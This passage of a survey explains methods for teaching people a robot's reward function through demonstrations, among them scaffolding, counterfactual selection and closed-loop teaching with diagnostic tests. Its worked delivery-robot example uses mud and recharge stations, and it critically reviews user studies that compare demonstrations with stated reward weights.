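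1. Choose the set-cover demonstrations and reserve the last places for them.
2. Sort the remaining demonstrations by the size of the class each one leaves, and group similar sizes into clusters. Make twice as many clusters as there are places to fill.
3. Draw candidates from every second cluster, so that neighbouring examples differ clearly in how much they reveal.
4. From each group of candidates, pick a map that closely resembles its neighbour in the lesson and has little clutter.
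5. Reverse the list, so that the lesson starts with the least informative example.

The set-cover demonstrations come last, even when one of them leaves a large class. Such a demonstration may set one tight limit on the weights, and showing it early could make a later example redundant.

In the fourth step, the algorithm compares how two maps look by recording which objects are in which cells and counting the differences. If the only difference is one patch of mud, and the robot goes straight on one map but takes a detour on the other, the viewer can tell what caused the change. The algorithm also measures clutter with a count chosen for each task, such as the number of mud patches, because a viewer may try to explain the route by mud that is too far away to affect the robot.

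### The study of order and appearance

Lee and his co-authors tested these ideas on 108 new participants in six groups of 18. Each person watched five demonstrations in each of three grid tasks, then drew the robot's best route on six new maps per task. One task was a version of the delivery task. In another, the robot chose between two goals, and in the third it could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each later step.

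Some participants saw the demonstrations from least to most informative, some saw the same ones in reverse, and some saw only highly informative ones. Half of each group saw simple maps that resembled their neighbours, and the other half saw cluttered maps that differed as much as possible.

The order of the demonstrations made almost no difference. Whether the demonstrations became more or less informative, people drew the best route in 89% of easy tests and 69% of medium ones. Those who saw only highly informative demonstrations did slightly worse on these tests (85% and 62%, not significant) but better on the hard ones, getting 46% correct, compared with 34% for those who saw increasingly informative demonstrations (p = .05). Overall, results in the three conditions were nearly equal (p = .98).

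Only the comparison between the two directions isolates the effect of order, because the third condition also changed which demonstrations people saw. The third condition's advantage on hard tests may come from people copying what they had seen, since hard tests look like highly informative demonstrations.

Appearance mattered more. On hard tests, people who saw the simple, similar maps got 45% right, compared with 31% for people who saw deliberately confusing maps (p < .001). The difference was not significant on easy or medium tests. This is the best evidence in the study for any of the proposed techniques, but the gain over an ordinary selection of maps may be smaller. The study also changed clutter and similarity together, so their separate effects are unknown. When Lee later analysed each task separately, both this benefit and the hard-test advantage of seeing only informative demonstrations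 were significant only in the skateboard task.

People also rated the simple, similar maps as more puzzling and more effortful. Participants couldn't replay a demonstration, and some mistook two nearly identical maps for the same map and thought the robot had changed its behavior for no apparent reason. A designer who changes one patch of mud should let people replay both demonstrations, and could outline the patch that changed, as *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests.

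### Why information depends on what the viewer has seen

The scaffolding algorithm rates every demonstration as if the viewer had seen nothing before it. For the delivery robot, this can put examples in the wrong order. By itself, the two-step detour around one patch is consistent with 7.4% of all possible weights. Crossing the band rather than taking four extra steps is consistent with about 46%, because it shows only that mud is no worse than four steps and that the robot doesn't waste steps. An algorithm that starts with the demonstration consistent with the most weights would show the band crossing first.

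How much a viewer learns from a demonstration depends on what they expected the robot to do. A viewer who doesn't yet know that the robot's reward function penalizes mud, for example, won't be surprised to see the robot walk straight through it.

A *counterfactual* is the behaviour a viewer expects and compares with the robot's actual route. Standard IRL can miss it because it changes one action at a time. Suppose the robot has to pass the band of mud twice, to fetch a package and then to deliver it. Changing a single action might send the robot round the mud on the way out and through it on the way back, which no reward function in this task would produce. A viewer who thinks mud is terrible expects the robot to go round both times.

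If the algorithm uses the wrong alternatives, it can misjudge a demonstration by assuming the viewer makes comparisons that nobody would make, or by missing the one comparison that the viewer does make.

### Choosing a demonstration that differs from the prediction

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the robot should work out what the viewer expects before deciding what to show. The method has six steps:

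1. Start with the set of weights the viewer might believe. This can be every possible set of weights, or only those in which steps lose points.
2. Draw a sample of weights from this set, spread out so that it represents different beliefs.
3. For every map in the pool, work out the route the robot would take under each of the sampled weights. These are the viewer's possible predictions.
4. Compare the robot's actual route with each prediction, and turn any difference into a limit on the weights.
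5. Show the demonstration whose limits together shrink the set of possible beliefs the most.
6. Update the set, draw a new sample from it, and repeat until no demonstration would shrink it further.

Suppose a viewer has seen the two-step detour, so they know that crossing mud is at least as bad as two steps. The algorithm samples four beliefs the viewer might hold, in which mud is as bad as 2.5, 3.5, 6 or 10 steps. On another map with one patch and a two-step detour, a viewer with any of these beliefs would expect the detour, so the demonstration would teach them nothing. On the map with the band, a viewer who believes mud is as bad as 6 or 10 steps would expect a four-step detour. The robot goes straight through, which rules out both beliefs.

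(In the fifth step, Lee and colleagues measure the reduction as a difference and Lee's thesis measures it as a ratio. Both pick the same demonstration, because every candidate starts from the same set of beliefs.)

The method always looks for the largest reduction, although the aim of scaffolding is a reduction the viewer can manage. Lee describes that aim using the *zone of proximal development*, the range between what a student can do alone and what they can do with help. He notes that the language app Duolingo targets this zone by choosing questions that a user is 81% likely to get right. That figure doesn't apply directly to demonstrations, since a viewer who already predicts the robot's route learns little from seeing it. There is no equally simple rule for how surprising a demonstration should be.

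### Teaching one trade-off at a time

Limiting the number of features in each demonstration also makes a lesson more manageable. *Feature scaffolding* starts with pairs of features, since a trade-off needs at least two. The delivery robot would first teach how mud compares with steps, then how recharging compares with steps, and finally trade-offs among all three.

The algorithm temporarily "masks" a feature by removing every demonstration that reveals anything about it. It then selects demonstrations by the counterfactual method until the remaining ones would add no new information, and moves on to the next mask. It starts by masking the feature that appears in the fewest constraints. Steps appear in most comparisons, so they stay available early on, and the other features can be measured against them.

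Three features need only a few masks, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. This version therefore becomes impractical when there are many features, which is also when Lee expects feature scaffolding to help more. He leaves a more efficient version to future work.

### Better on hard tests, worse on easy ones

Lee and colleagues divided 216 participants into four groups of 54. Two groups saw demonstrations chosen by the counterfactual method, and two saw demonstrations chosen by the 2021 method. One group in each pair also had feature scaffolding. The researchers excluded four people who performed unusually poorly and analysed the results of the other 212.

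Participants learned three tasks: delivery (five demonstrations), a grid with two types of penalised tile (five), and a skateboard task in which a designated path also reduced the penalty for each step (seven). All four groups saw simple maps, each similar to the ones before and after it, and could replay them. For every group, the final demonstrations in theory narrowed the possible reward weights to an equally small set. Participants then drew the best route on two easy, two medium and two hard maps per task.

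Counterfactual selection had no significant effect across all tests combined (p = .49). It raised scores on hard tests, where people taught by this method got 44% right, compared with 37% for the 2021 method (p = .048), but lowered scores on easy tests, where they got 83% right, compared with 90% (p = .002). People taught by the counterfactual method also reported more mental effort, replayed demonstrations slightly more often, and spent longer on the tests.

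Feature scaffolding had no significant effect on average (p = .18), but the results for the four groups suggest that this average is also misleading:

| How the lesson was chosen | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| 2021 method, with feature scaffolding | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Counterfactual | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Counterfactual, with feature scaffolding | 91% | 45% | 68% |

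The entire loss on easy tests came from the group that had counterfactual selection without feature scaffolding, which did significantly worse on those tests than each of the other groups. People who had both techniques did as well on easy tests as any other group and scored highest on hard ones, although the overall differences between groups were not significant. They also reported the most effort, a median of 3 out of 5 compared with 2 in every other group.

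The mixed result came almost entirely from the skateboard task, where counterfactual selection raised the score on hard tests from 27% to 49% but lowered it on easy tests from 77% to 59%. Averaged over the three tasks, those changes are about as large as the study's overall effects. Lee found no significant difference in the delivery or tiles task, so the study gives little reason to expect counterfactual selection to help the delivery robot's viewers.

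### Did the lesson move on too soon?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations differed too much from what people expected. In his thesis, Lee adds that the lesson may have moved past the early ideas too quickly, with no check that people had understood them.

The table offers some support for this. Feature scaffolding limits the early demonstrations to two features at a time, and it removed the loss on easy tests. Without scaffolding, the counterfactual method would start with the delivery map that has three patches of mud, an eight-step detour and a recharge station. For a viewer who knows only that steps lose points, that map is the most informative in the pool, because it leaves just 4.3% of all possible weights. But a beginner would have to explain two decisions at once before seeing either alone.

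The size of the jumps may matter less than how many features they involve. In the delivery and skateboard tasks, the researchers had the counterfactual method without feature scaffolding take smaller jumps, by choosing demonstrations with 70% of the largest possible gain, so that every group got the same number of demonstrations. The group taught this way still did worst on easy tests.

Lee also offers a competing explanation, that people may have remembered the later demonstrations better and copied them. The information needed for hard tests tended to come later in the lesson than the information needed for easy ones. An ideal learner who knows the weights precisely enough to pass a hard test would also pass the easy ones, so the higher hard-test scores may not mean that people understood the weights better. But the scores are group averages, and the lesson could have helped some people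 while confusing others.

The study doesn't show whether the lesson moved on too soon, because it didn't vary the pace alone. A direct test would keep the same demonstrations in the same order and add practice after the early ones for some participants. If the pace was too fast, these participants' scores on easy tests should recover without a loss on hard tests.

### Measuring the difficulty of a test

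Both studies needed to sort the test maps by difficulty before anyone took the tests. For the 2021 study, Lee, Admoni and Simmons used the size of the correct route's behaviour equivalence class, which is the set of reward weights that lead to that route. The larger the set, the easier the test should be, because a person can predict the route with a rougher idea of the reward.

This measure is the same for every test taker. Lee and colleagues replaced it with the overlap between the weights a person might believe and the weights that lead to the correct route. The smaller the overlap, the harder that person should find the test.

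Suppose a viewer of the map with the band has seen no demonstrations and knows only that steps lose points. If all the weights they still consider possible are equally likely, 92% of those weights lead to the correct prediction that the robot will cross the band. After the viewer sees the robot avoid a single patch, only 47% do. The first demonstration makes the test harder, but the 2021 measure doesn't change because the class of the correct route stays the same.

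Both measures separated easy tests from hard ones:

| Measure | Easy tests correct | Medium | Hard | Correlation of difficulty with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the class (162 people) | 89% | 68% | 36% | −0.40 |
| Overlap with beliefs (212 people) | 86% | 71% | 40% | −0.36 |

The first row combines both 2021 studies, which drew on the same tests. The differences between all three levels were significant for each measure, and people were moderately less confident on harder tests. These figures don't show which measure is better, because the studies used different tasks and lessons. The 2022 study also didn't test whether the overlap can be tailored to individuals, because it assumed that everyone held the same belief after learning whether each weight was positive or negative. The researchers chose tests from well-separated clusters, so the results provide little evidence about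 whether either measure can rank two tests of similar difficulty.

The size of the class also underestimated difficulty in the 2021 tasks when the robot quit immediately, which it could do if finishing the task would lose more than it gained. Half of all possible weights were typically consistent with quitting, so the measure rated it as easy to predict. People in pilot tests found it hard, probably because they first had to find the best route and then compare it with doing nothing. Lee removed this option from later tasks.

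Despite these limits, sorting tests by difficulty before comparing lessons is worthwhile. Both studies found a difference between lessons only when they analyzed each difficulty level separately instead of averaging over all tests.

### A four-example lesson for the delivery robot

The following lesson combines these ideas. As before, crossing mud once is as bad as taking r steps, and a recharge makes up for b extra steps. The true values are r = 3 and b = 3.5. The viewer starts out knowing only that steps lose points. The fourth column gives the share of the remaining possible weights that would have led the viewer to predict the robot's choice, again treating those weights as equally likely.

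| Example | What the robot does | What follows | Beliefs that predict it | Weights still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes round one patch of mud, for two extra steps | r ≥ 2 | 15% | 7.4% |
| 2 | Crosses the band instead of taking four extra steps | r ≤ 4 | 47% | 3.5% |
| 3 | Crosses one patch of mud to recharge, for no extra steps | b ≥ r | 16% | 0.55% |
| 4 | Ignores a recharge station that adds four steps | b ≤ 4 | 38% | 0.21% |

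**Example 1** comes first because the others depend on knowing that mud is bad. Few of the beliefs a viewer might hold would lead them to expect the detour, but it is easy to interpret because only the mud on the map could explain it.

**Example 2** follows immediately, while the viewer may still think that the robot always avoids mud. If the direct route runs along a wall, the designer can make the second map by adding one patch of mud to the first, which makes the detour two steps longer. Everything else stays the same, so the viewer can see why the robot behaved differently.

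**Example 3** introduces recharging. The viewer now has a rough idea of how bad mud is and can use it as a yardstick. A robot that enters mud to reach the station must value the recharge at least as much as it dislikes the mud. Both routes have the same number of steps, so there are only two features to weigh. (The map needs walls that block any short, mud-free way to the station, because the robot would otherwise take two extra steps to stay out of the mud.)

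**Example 4** corrects the likely overreaction to Example 3, which is to think that the robot will go anywhere to recharge. It would teach much less if it were shown third, before the viewer had any reason to think that the robot wants to recharge. At that point, 90% of the viewer's possible beliefs already predict that the robot will ignore the station, compared with only 38% after Example 3.

An exact learner could skip Example 2, but without it people would see the robot enter mud only when it was going to recharge. With all four examples, the remaining weights give the right prediction in all five situations from the table at the start, including one that isn't in the lesson, where the robot takes two extra steps to recharge.

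The map with three patches and a station could come fifth. It would cut the remaining weights by about two thirds, to 0.065%, and by then the viewer would have seen the robot avoid mud and ignore a station in separate demonstrations.

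## Test the person during teaching and correct misunderstandings

The four-example lesson is the same for everyone. Examples 3 and 4 build on what Examples 1 and 2 teach about mud, so a viewer who misunderstood Example 2 will carry the mistake through the rest of the lesson. The robot can't detect the mistake until the final test, when it is too late to correct it.

Lee and colleagues (2024) put tests inside the lesson and used people's answers to decide what to show next, which they call *closed-loop teaching*. The tests reveal what a person has misunderstood, but they might improve the lesson even if the robot ignored the answers, because education researchers have found that people learn more when they spend part of their study time taking tests (the *testing effect*).

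### The teaching loop

The method has six steps:

1. Choose the limits on the weights to teach, by scaffolding and counterfactual selection, and group related limits into lessons. One lesson might cover the lower and upper limits on the penalty for mud.
2. Show the demonstrations for the first lesson, each adding one new limit where possible.
3. Give a *diagnostic test*, in which the person draws the robot's route on an unfamiliar, cluttered map.
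4. If the route is right, go on to the next lesson. If it is wrong, show the person how it differs from the robot's route, and work out which limit they missed.
5. Show a *remedial demonstration* of that limit on a simple map, then give a remedial test on a cluttered one.
6. If the person fails again, keep giving feedback and new tests, without more demonstrations, until they pass.

The limit in the fourth step comes from comparing the two routes, so it may differ from the limits the lesson taught. For example, suppose the lesson taught that crossing mud is no worse than taking four steps. Someone who then draws a six-step detour to avoid one mud crossing has missed a looser limit, that mud is no worse than six steps.

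Lee and his co-authors justify the sixth step by the testing effect. An earlier description of the method, *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2023), also cites the *expertise reversal effect*, the finding that people who already know a subject well gain more from further tests than from further instruction. That effect is an odd reason to stop showing demonstrations to someone who has just failed twice, but the feedback shows them the correct route each time, so they still see examples.

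The sixth step ends only when the person passes. One participant in the 2024 study failed similar tests so many times that the researchers excluded their data, suspecting they weren't paying attention. A practical lesson should limit the number of attempts and then switch to another method, such as telling the person how bad mud is.

### One wrong answer about mud

Suppose a viewer called Carl sees the robot take two extra steps to avoid one patch of mud, then cross the band of mud rather than take four extra steps to avoid it. If r is the number of steps that are as bad as crossing mud once, these demonstrations show that r is between 2 and 4.

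The diagnostic test is a larger map with a similar band, plus several patches of mud too far away to matter. Carl remembers the detour better than the crossing, so he draws a route around the band. His route has four extra steps and no mud, while the robot's crosses mud once, so Carl's earns one point less. His route would be best only if r were at least 4. Carl therefore missed the limit r ≤ 4.

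The robot shows Carl both routes, then demonstrates the crossing again on a map that has only the band of mud on it. In the remedial test, the band is in a new place and the clutter is back. If Carl now crosses the mud, the robot moves on to recharging. If he goes round again, the robot shows him the correct route and gives him another test.

The method treats Carl's mistake as evidence of what he believes about the weights, but the mistake could have another cause. He may know that mud is as bad as three steps but have miscounted the steps in the detour. In that case, practice comparing routes would help him more than another demonstration about mud.

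### Why exact elimination fails

The robot needs to track what Carl believes to choose examples that will surprise him. If it treats him as an exact learner, it will assume after the two mud demonstrations that he has ruled out every value of r above 4. But his answer on the test implies that r is at least 4, so the only value left is 4. If he had drawn a six-step detour, no value would be left.

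Lee and colleagues describe this as two constraints that are identical except that they point in opposite directions. A model that only eliminates candidate reward functions cannot represent a person who saw a demonstration but forgot it, misread it or failed to apply it.

### A particle filter of the person's beliefs

Lee and his co-authors replaced exact elimination with a *particle filter*, a standard method for tracking something uncertain with a large set of guesses. Each guess, or *particle*, consists of a set of reward weights that the person might believe are correct and a number for how likely the person is to believe that.

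Every demonstration or wrong answer gives at least one constraint. Particles that satisfy the constraint keep their plausibility. Lee and colleagues multiply the plausibility of the other particles by e^(−2d), where d is a particle's distance from the constraint's boundary, so those farther from the boundary lose more. They chose the 2 by trial. The algorithm then rescales all the plausibilities so that they add up to 100%.

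The table applies this rule to Carl with only three particles. All three have the right value for recharging and differ only in their penalty for mud. For simplicity, each event gives one constraint.

| After this event | Mud is harmless | Three steps (true) | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The robot goes round one patch | 23% | 38% | 38% |
| The robot crosses the band | 25% | 40% | 35% |
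| Carl goes round the band in the test | 17% | 42% | 41% |

An exact learner would have eliminated the first particle after the first demonstration and the third particle after the second demonstration. Carl's answer would then have eliminated the true value as well. The particle filter instead makes six steps almost as plausible as three. A second mistake of the same kind would make six steps more plausible, at 46% compared with 43% for three.

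After many updates, a few particles can hold nearly all of the plausibility, so the rest barely affect the estimate. The algorithm fixes this by *resampling*: it draws a new set of particles, favouring the most plausible ones, and shifts each slightly at random so that they aren't identical. It resamples only when too few particles have significant plausibility, because resampling too often would bunch them so tightly that they could no longer follow a change in the person's beliefs. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, kept the same 1,000 candidates throughout a lesson.

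Sometimes an answer contradicts almost every particle. Suppose Carl has answered everything correctly, so the particles have gathered around the true weights. Then he sends the robot on a huge detour. There are no particles near his new belief, so lowering the plausibility of the existing ones wouldn't help. The algorithm therefore does a *reset*, which adds fresh particles from the region that fits his answer. Lee and his co-authors borrowed the idea from robot navigation, where a robot must work out its position again after someone picks it up and moves it.

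To choose a remedial demonstration, the algorithm picks 25 well-spread particles and works out which route Carl would expect under each. It then looks for a map where the robot's actual route differs from those expectations in a way that teaches the missed limit. Planning all these routes during a lesson would be slow, so Lee, Simmons and Admoni solve the task in advance for 2,500 sets of weights and match each particle to the nearest set (*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency (Supplementary Material)*).

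### Results of the 2024 study

The researchers recruited 206 people online and compared three versions of the lesson, with 68 people in each group after two exclusions. One group saw only demonstrations. Another also took diagnostic tests and got feedback on their answers. The third got all of this plus remedial demonstrations and repeated tests. Everyone learned a delivery task and a harder skateboard task, then drew the robot's route on six new maps for each. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group, at 11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard task.

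The table shows average regret, which is how much less reward people's routes earned than the best routes. Lee and colleagues report the bottom row and the first and last figures for the skateboard task. The other four figures are approximations derived from the averages they give.

| Task | Demonstrations only | With tests and feedback | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
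| Skateboard | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = .027). Regret in the group with tests and feedback fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. Most of the gain came from the skateboard task, where the full loop's advantage over demonstrations alone was significant on its own (p = .014). One likely reason is that people make fewer mistakes on an easier task, so the loop has less to correct. For the delivery robot, the gain of 0.07 is about a third of the penalty for one step, if the weight vector has length one.

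People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .41). In the skateboard task, people who had tests and feedback but no remedial demonstrations rated the lesson less usable than people who saw only demonstrations (averages of 2.64 and 3.21 out of 5, p = .006). Several people in the first group wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. A designer who adds tests should therefore have more examples ready for people who fail them.

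The evidence for the 43% reduction is weaker than its p-value suggests. In a plan published in 2023, Lee and his co-authors said they would measure performance by the share of routes that were exactly right. They report that this measure gave no significant results, so they used regret instead. Regret is a reasonable measure, but switching to it after the first one failed increased the probability of getting a significant result by chance.

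### What the comparison cannot separate

The full loop adds tests, feedback, remedial demonstrations and repeated tests to the demonstrations-only lesson, and it adapts to each person. Tests and feedback alone came with a reduction of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for the full loop. The additional 0.05 could come from the remedial demonstrations, the extra tests or chance.

Practice is another possible explanation. Before the final test, in which everyone drew routes, people in the full loop had already drawn several in the tests during the lesson and seen corrections. People who saw only demonstrations drew their first route for a task in the final test. The full-loop group may have become better at finding routes without learning more about the weights. A test of the weights at the end of the study would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

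Although the median amount of teaching was the same across groups, people in the full loop who struggled got more than the median and those who did well got less. Everyone in the other groups got about the same amount. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving extra time to the people who needed it, regardless of what the robot showed them.

Lee mentions in a footnote that the full-loop group took part first, because the researchers needed its median to set the length of the other lessons. They therefore could not assign people at random between the full loop and the other two versions, and the people available at different times may have differed. Both excluded participants were also from the full-loop group. One was the participant who kept failing, and the other made no mistakes in the diagnostic tests and so never saw any remedial teaching. Excluding them probably shifted the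 group's average in opposite directions.

A better comparison would pair each person in the full loop with someone who gets the same demonstrations and tests, regardless of how they answer. Any difference between the two groups would then come from adapting the lesson to the person. To show what the remedial demonstrations add, another group could take the repeated tests without them.

### Explaining answers and correcting wrong routes

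Narayan kept the version with tests and feedback but changed the task in the tests. One group drew the robot's route as before, and a second group drew it and explained their reasoning in writing. A third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then drew and explained the right one. The wrong routes were common mistakes from the 2024 study, such as cutting through mud as if mud were less than twice as bad as a step.

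The idea came from mathematics teaching, where students who correct mistakes in worked examples tend to do better on later tests, though not always on immediate ones. So Narayan tested 39 people straight after the lesson, and 30 of them returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The type of test made no significant difference on either occasion. The two new groups got slightly more routes right on the second test than on the first, while the ordinary group got slightly fewer. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but the groups had only 8 to 12 people by then, and the difference could easily be chance (p = .59).

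The written explanations may be more useful for diagnosing misunderstandings. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly discussed the features and their trade-offs, which an IRL learner would also weigh, and two mostly referred back to earlier examples. Carl's explanation might show whether he overestimates the penalty for mud or copied the first demonstration, which is unclear from his route.

### Letting people ask for examples

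A person who is unsure about something can also ask the robot to show them. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) presents a system that lets people set up a situation and see what the robot would do. The paper compares three ways of teaching: examples chosen by an algorithm, examples requested by the person, and a mixture in which the person decided how many of each to see.

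The study had 24 participants and three simulated robots, which did rescue work, moved around a room and sorted recycling. Each person learned about each robot in a different way and could see 25 examples, each showing one action. They then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations.

People scored higher on average with the mixture than with the algorithm's examples for all three robots. The largest gap was for the recycling robot, where the averages were 90% and 68%, but only eight people learned about that robot in each way. Overall, the teaching method had no significant effect on people's predictions (p = .17) or on how well they ranked the robot's objectives (p = .22). It did affect their ratings of the learning experience (p = .049), and three quarters of the participants wanted both kinds of example and control over the proportions.

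Even if the mixture had clearly beaten the algorithm-only lessons, the reason would have been unclear, because the two used different algorithms. The algorithm-only lessons used Huang and colleagues' method, while the mixture used a new one that plans several examples ahead. The mixture also did about as well as requests alone, so there is little sign that people needed the algorithm's examples.

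Qian and Unhelkar themselves still make a good argument for combining them. People can ask only about what they know they don't understand. If Carl is sure that the robot always avoids mud, he has no reason to ask about a long band. A diagnostic test would show him that he is wrong, and he could then try bands of different lengths to find out at what length the robot stops going round. The system in this study included quiz questions but gave no feedback on the answers, so people who wanted to check an answer had to use up an example.

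### When the robot doesn't know how a person learns

Closed-loop teaching updates the robot's model of what each person believes, but it assumes that everyone learns from examples in the same way. *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) removes this assumption. The robot starts with several possible ways of learning and infers from a person's responses which one fits them.

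In the paper's example, a robot arm reaches for either a cup or a plate, and a person watches part of the movement and guesses the goal. Some people learn most from exaggerated movements and others from direct ones. The table shows how confident each kind of learner would be that the goal is the plate after seeing one movement towards it, if they started at 50%. It uses the paper's probabilities and assumes that learners consider the three possible movements towards the cup equally unlikely.

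| Movement towards the plate | Learns best from exaggeration | Learns best from direct movement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67% | 78% | 72% |
| Slightly exaggerated | 86% | 67% | 76% |
| Fully exaggerated | 90% | 60% | 75% |

A robot that considers the two kinds of learner equally likely should start with slight exaggeration, which works best on average across the two. If the person's confidence then rises to about 86%, they probably learn best from exaggeration, and the robot can exaggerate fully next time. If it rises to only 67%, the robot should move directly.

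With 100,000 simulated users, this robot taught faster than robots that always assumed one kind of learner. After about five movements, it taught as well as a robot that knew from the start how each user learned, even when it started with a wrong assumption about the mix of users. But the study had no human participants, and the simulated users told the robot exactly how confident they were in each goal. A route on a map reveals much less, so the delivery robot would need more answers to learn the same amount about a person.

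Losey and O'Malley also suggest choosing some examples so that the person's response reveals how they learn. Suppose Carl has seen both mud demonstrations and correctly predicts that the delivery robot will go round a single patch. The robot could then test him on a map with a band of mud two cells thick, where the detour takes four extra steps. If he has inferred that crossing one cell of mud is at least as bad as taking two extra steps, he should expect the robot to go round, because crossing two cells is at least as bad as taking four. If he is copying the demonstrations, he may expect it to go straight through, as it did at the last band.

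If the robot used a particle filter that tracks only the weights, it would infer from that mistake that Carl thinks mud is less bad than two steps, and it would demonstrate another detour. If Carl is copying, it would help him more to see demonstrations of the thick band and the thin band side by side, so that he can see why the robot treats them differently.

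## Choose between showing behaviour, stating the weights and doing both

The robot could also tell Carl that crossing mud is as bad as taking three steps. That one sentence states its whole reward function and gives the weights more precisely than a few demonstrations could. But Carl would still have to work out which route follows from the weights. A demonstration shows him the route, at least on one map, because the robot has already done the planning, though he then has to infer the weights himself.

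### The work that each method leaves to the person

Suppose Dana has read the delivery robot's weights: −3 for crossing mud, +3.5 for recharging and −1 for each step. On a new map, visiting a recharge station adds two steps to the route. Dana calculates 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, so the station is worth visiting. If the detour also crosses a patch of mud, the result is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, and the robot should skip the station.

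The arithmetic is easy once Dana knows which routes to compare. Finding the routes can be harder. On the next map, the direct route takes five steps and crosses one patch of mud, and there is a station nearby. The robot has four sensible options:

| Route | Mud | Recharges | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the mud | 1 | 0 | 5 | −8 |
| Round the mud | 0 | 0 | 7 | −7 |
| Through the mud, then to the station | 1 | 1 | 7 | −6.5 |
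| Round the mud, then to the station | 0 | 1 | 9 | −5.5 |

The robot takes the longest route. If Dana considers only going through the mud or around it, she will predict the seven-step detour, which gives a regret of 1.5, even though she knows every weight exactly.

Eli has watched the four-example lesson instead. He doesn't know the exact weights, but if he drew every inference, he knows that crossing mud is as bad as two to four steps, and that a recharge makes up for at least one mud crossing but no more than four steps. These limits are enough to rank the longest route first, or tied for first at the very edge of the limits, so more precise numbers wouldn't help him on this map.

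However, Eli also has to think of the longest route, which is the right answer, and the lesson may lead him to reject it. He saw the robot ignore a station that added four steps, and this route is four steps longer than the direct one.

Eli and Dana both have to plan when they see a new map. Eli also had to infer the weights, but he has seen four finished plans, while Dana has seen none. He can't learn more about the weights from demonstrations than she already knows. If people still predict routes better after watching demonstrations than after being told the weights, the benefit must come from something else, such as seeing what good routes look like, practising, or copying.

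### Other ways to explain a reward

Researchers have also tested explanations that fall between a list of weights and a demonstration.

An *abstraction* groups several features into a broader one. Suppose the delivery robot also had to deal with gravel, which is as bad as one step, and ice, which is as bad as five. A person could be told only that "difficult ground" is as bad as three steps. They would then expect the robot to take a two-step detour around any patch, which is right for mud and ice but wrong for gravel. They would expect it to cross the patch if the detour took four steps, which is right for mud and gravel but wrong for ice. The person gets four of the six predictions right by remembering one number instead of three.

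*Reward-decomposition bars* split an agent's expected reward for an action into categories. On the map with four routes, the bars for the longest route would show +3.5 for recharging and −9 for steps, and those for the direct route would show −3 for mud and −5 for steps. *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of a scene that affect the agent's decision, such as the station.

Bars and saliency maps each explain a single decision. They suit someone who wants to know why the robot just turned left, but someone who wants to predict a different route still has to generalise. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested both with 124 non-experts. Only the group that saw both formed a better mental model of the agent than the group that got no explanation.

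Words can also state a trade-off without giving numbers. Lee uses the rook in chess to compare the strengths of language and demonstrations. One sentence can explain that a rook moves along rows and columns, while demonstrating every possible move would take a long time. But the listener must already know what rows and columns are. Everyday words can also be ambiguous, but a demonstration with a band of mud can show what counts as a "long" detour.

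### Evidence for stating the weights

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah planned an experiment to compare six types of explanation and described four kinds of complexity that might affect which type worked best. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports their results. Stating the reward directly was effective however many features it had, but more features increased workload and reduced understanding.

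Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than every other type except direct information. When there were many features, abstractions also came with a lower workload and better ratings. Giving people all or nearly all of the reward information came with a higher workload.

This is good evidence that people can use stated weights, but weaker evidence against demonstrations, because the experiment's demonstrations weren't designed to teach the reward. According to Lee, the demonstrations came from Highlights, which selects the moments when a mistake would do the most harm rather than those that reveal the weights.

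The 2021 plan proposed showing the best and worst trajectories instead, but this has a similar weakness. The delivery robot's worst trajectory might cross every patch of mud on the map. Almost any reward function that penalises mud would rank that trajectory below the best one, so a viewer would learn little about the size of the penalty from the comparison.

The tests may also have favoured stated weights. Lee notes that the experiment measured understanding partly by asking people to select the relevant features and describe how the agent made decisions. People who have just read a list of features and weights can answer these questions from the list.

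### Evidence for demonstrations with practice

Lee wanted to know whether stated weights would also do better than his closed-loop lesson. His thesis describes a study with 204 people in three groups of 68:

- One group read the weights on an information page, as a bar graph with exact numbers, and then went straight to the final test.
- Another group took the closed-loop lesson, with its demonstrations, practice tests and feedback.
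- The remaining group got both the weights and the lesson.

Everyone learned the features first. People who were given the weights could see them on every later page, including during the final test. The tasks and the final test were the same as in the 2024 study of closed-loop teaching. The table shows people's average regret.

| What people received | Delivery | Skateboard | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
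| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.66 |
| Closed-loop lesson only | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Weights and lesson | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Across the two tasks, people who had the lesson, with or without the weights, did significantly better than those who had only the weights (p < .001 for both). In the delivery task alone, people who had both did significantly better than those who had only the weights (p = .005), but the advantage of the lesson by itself was not significant (p = .08). Adding the weights to the lesson made no significant difference in either task.

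### Why the skateboard task needs more planning

Both tasks have three features. In the skateboard task, the robot loses 1 point for each step, but gets back 0.825 if it is riding a skateboard and 0.4875 if it is on a designated path. The skateboard's value depends on how far away it is and how far the robot will ride it.

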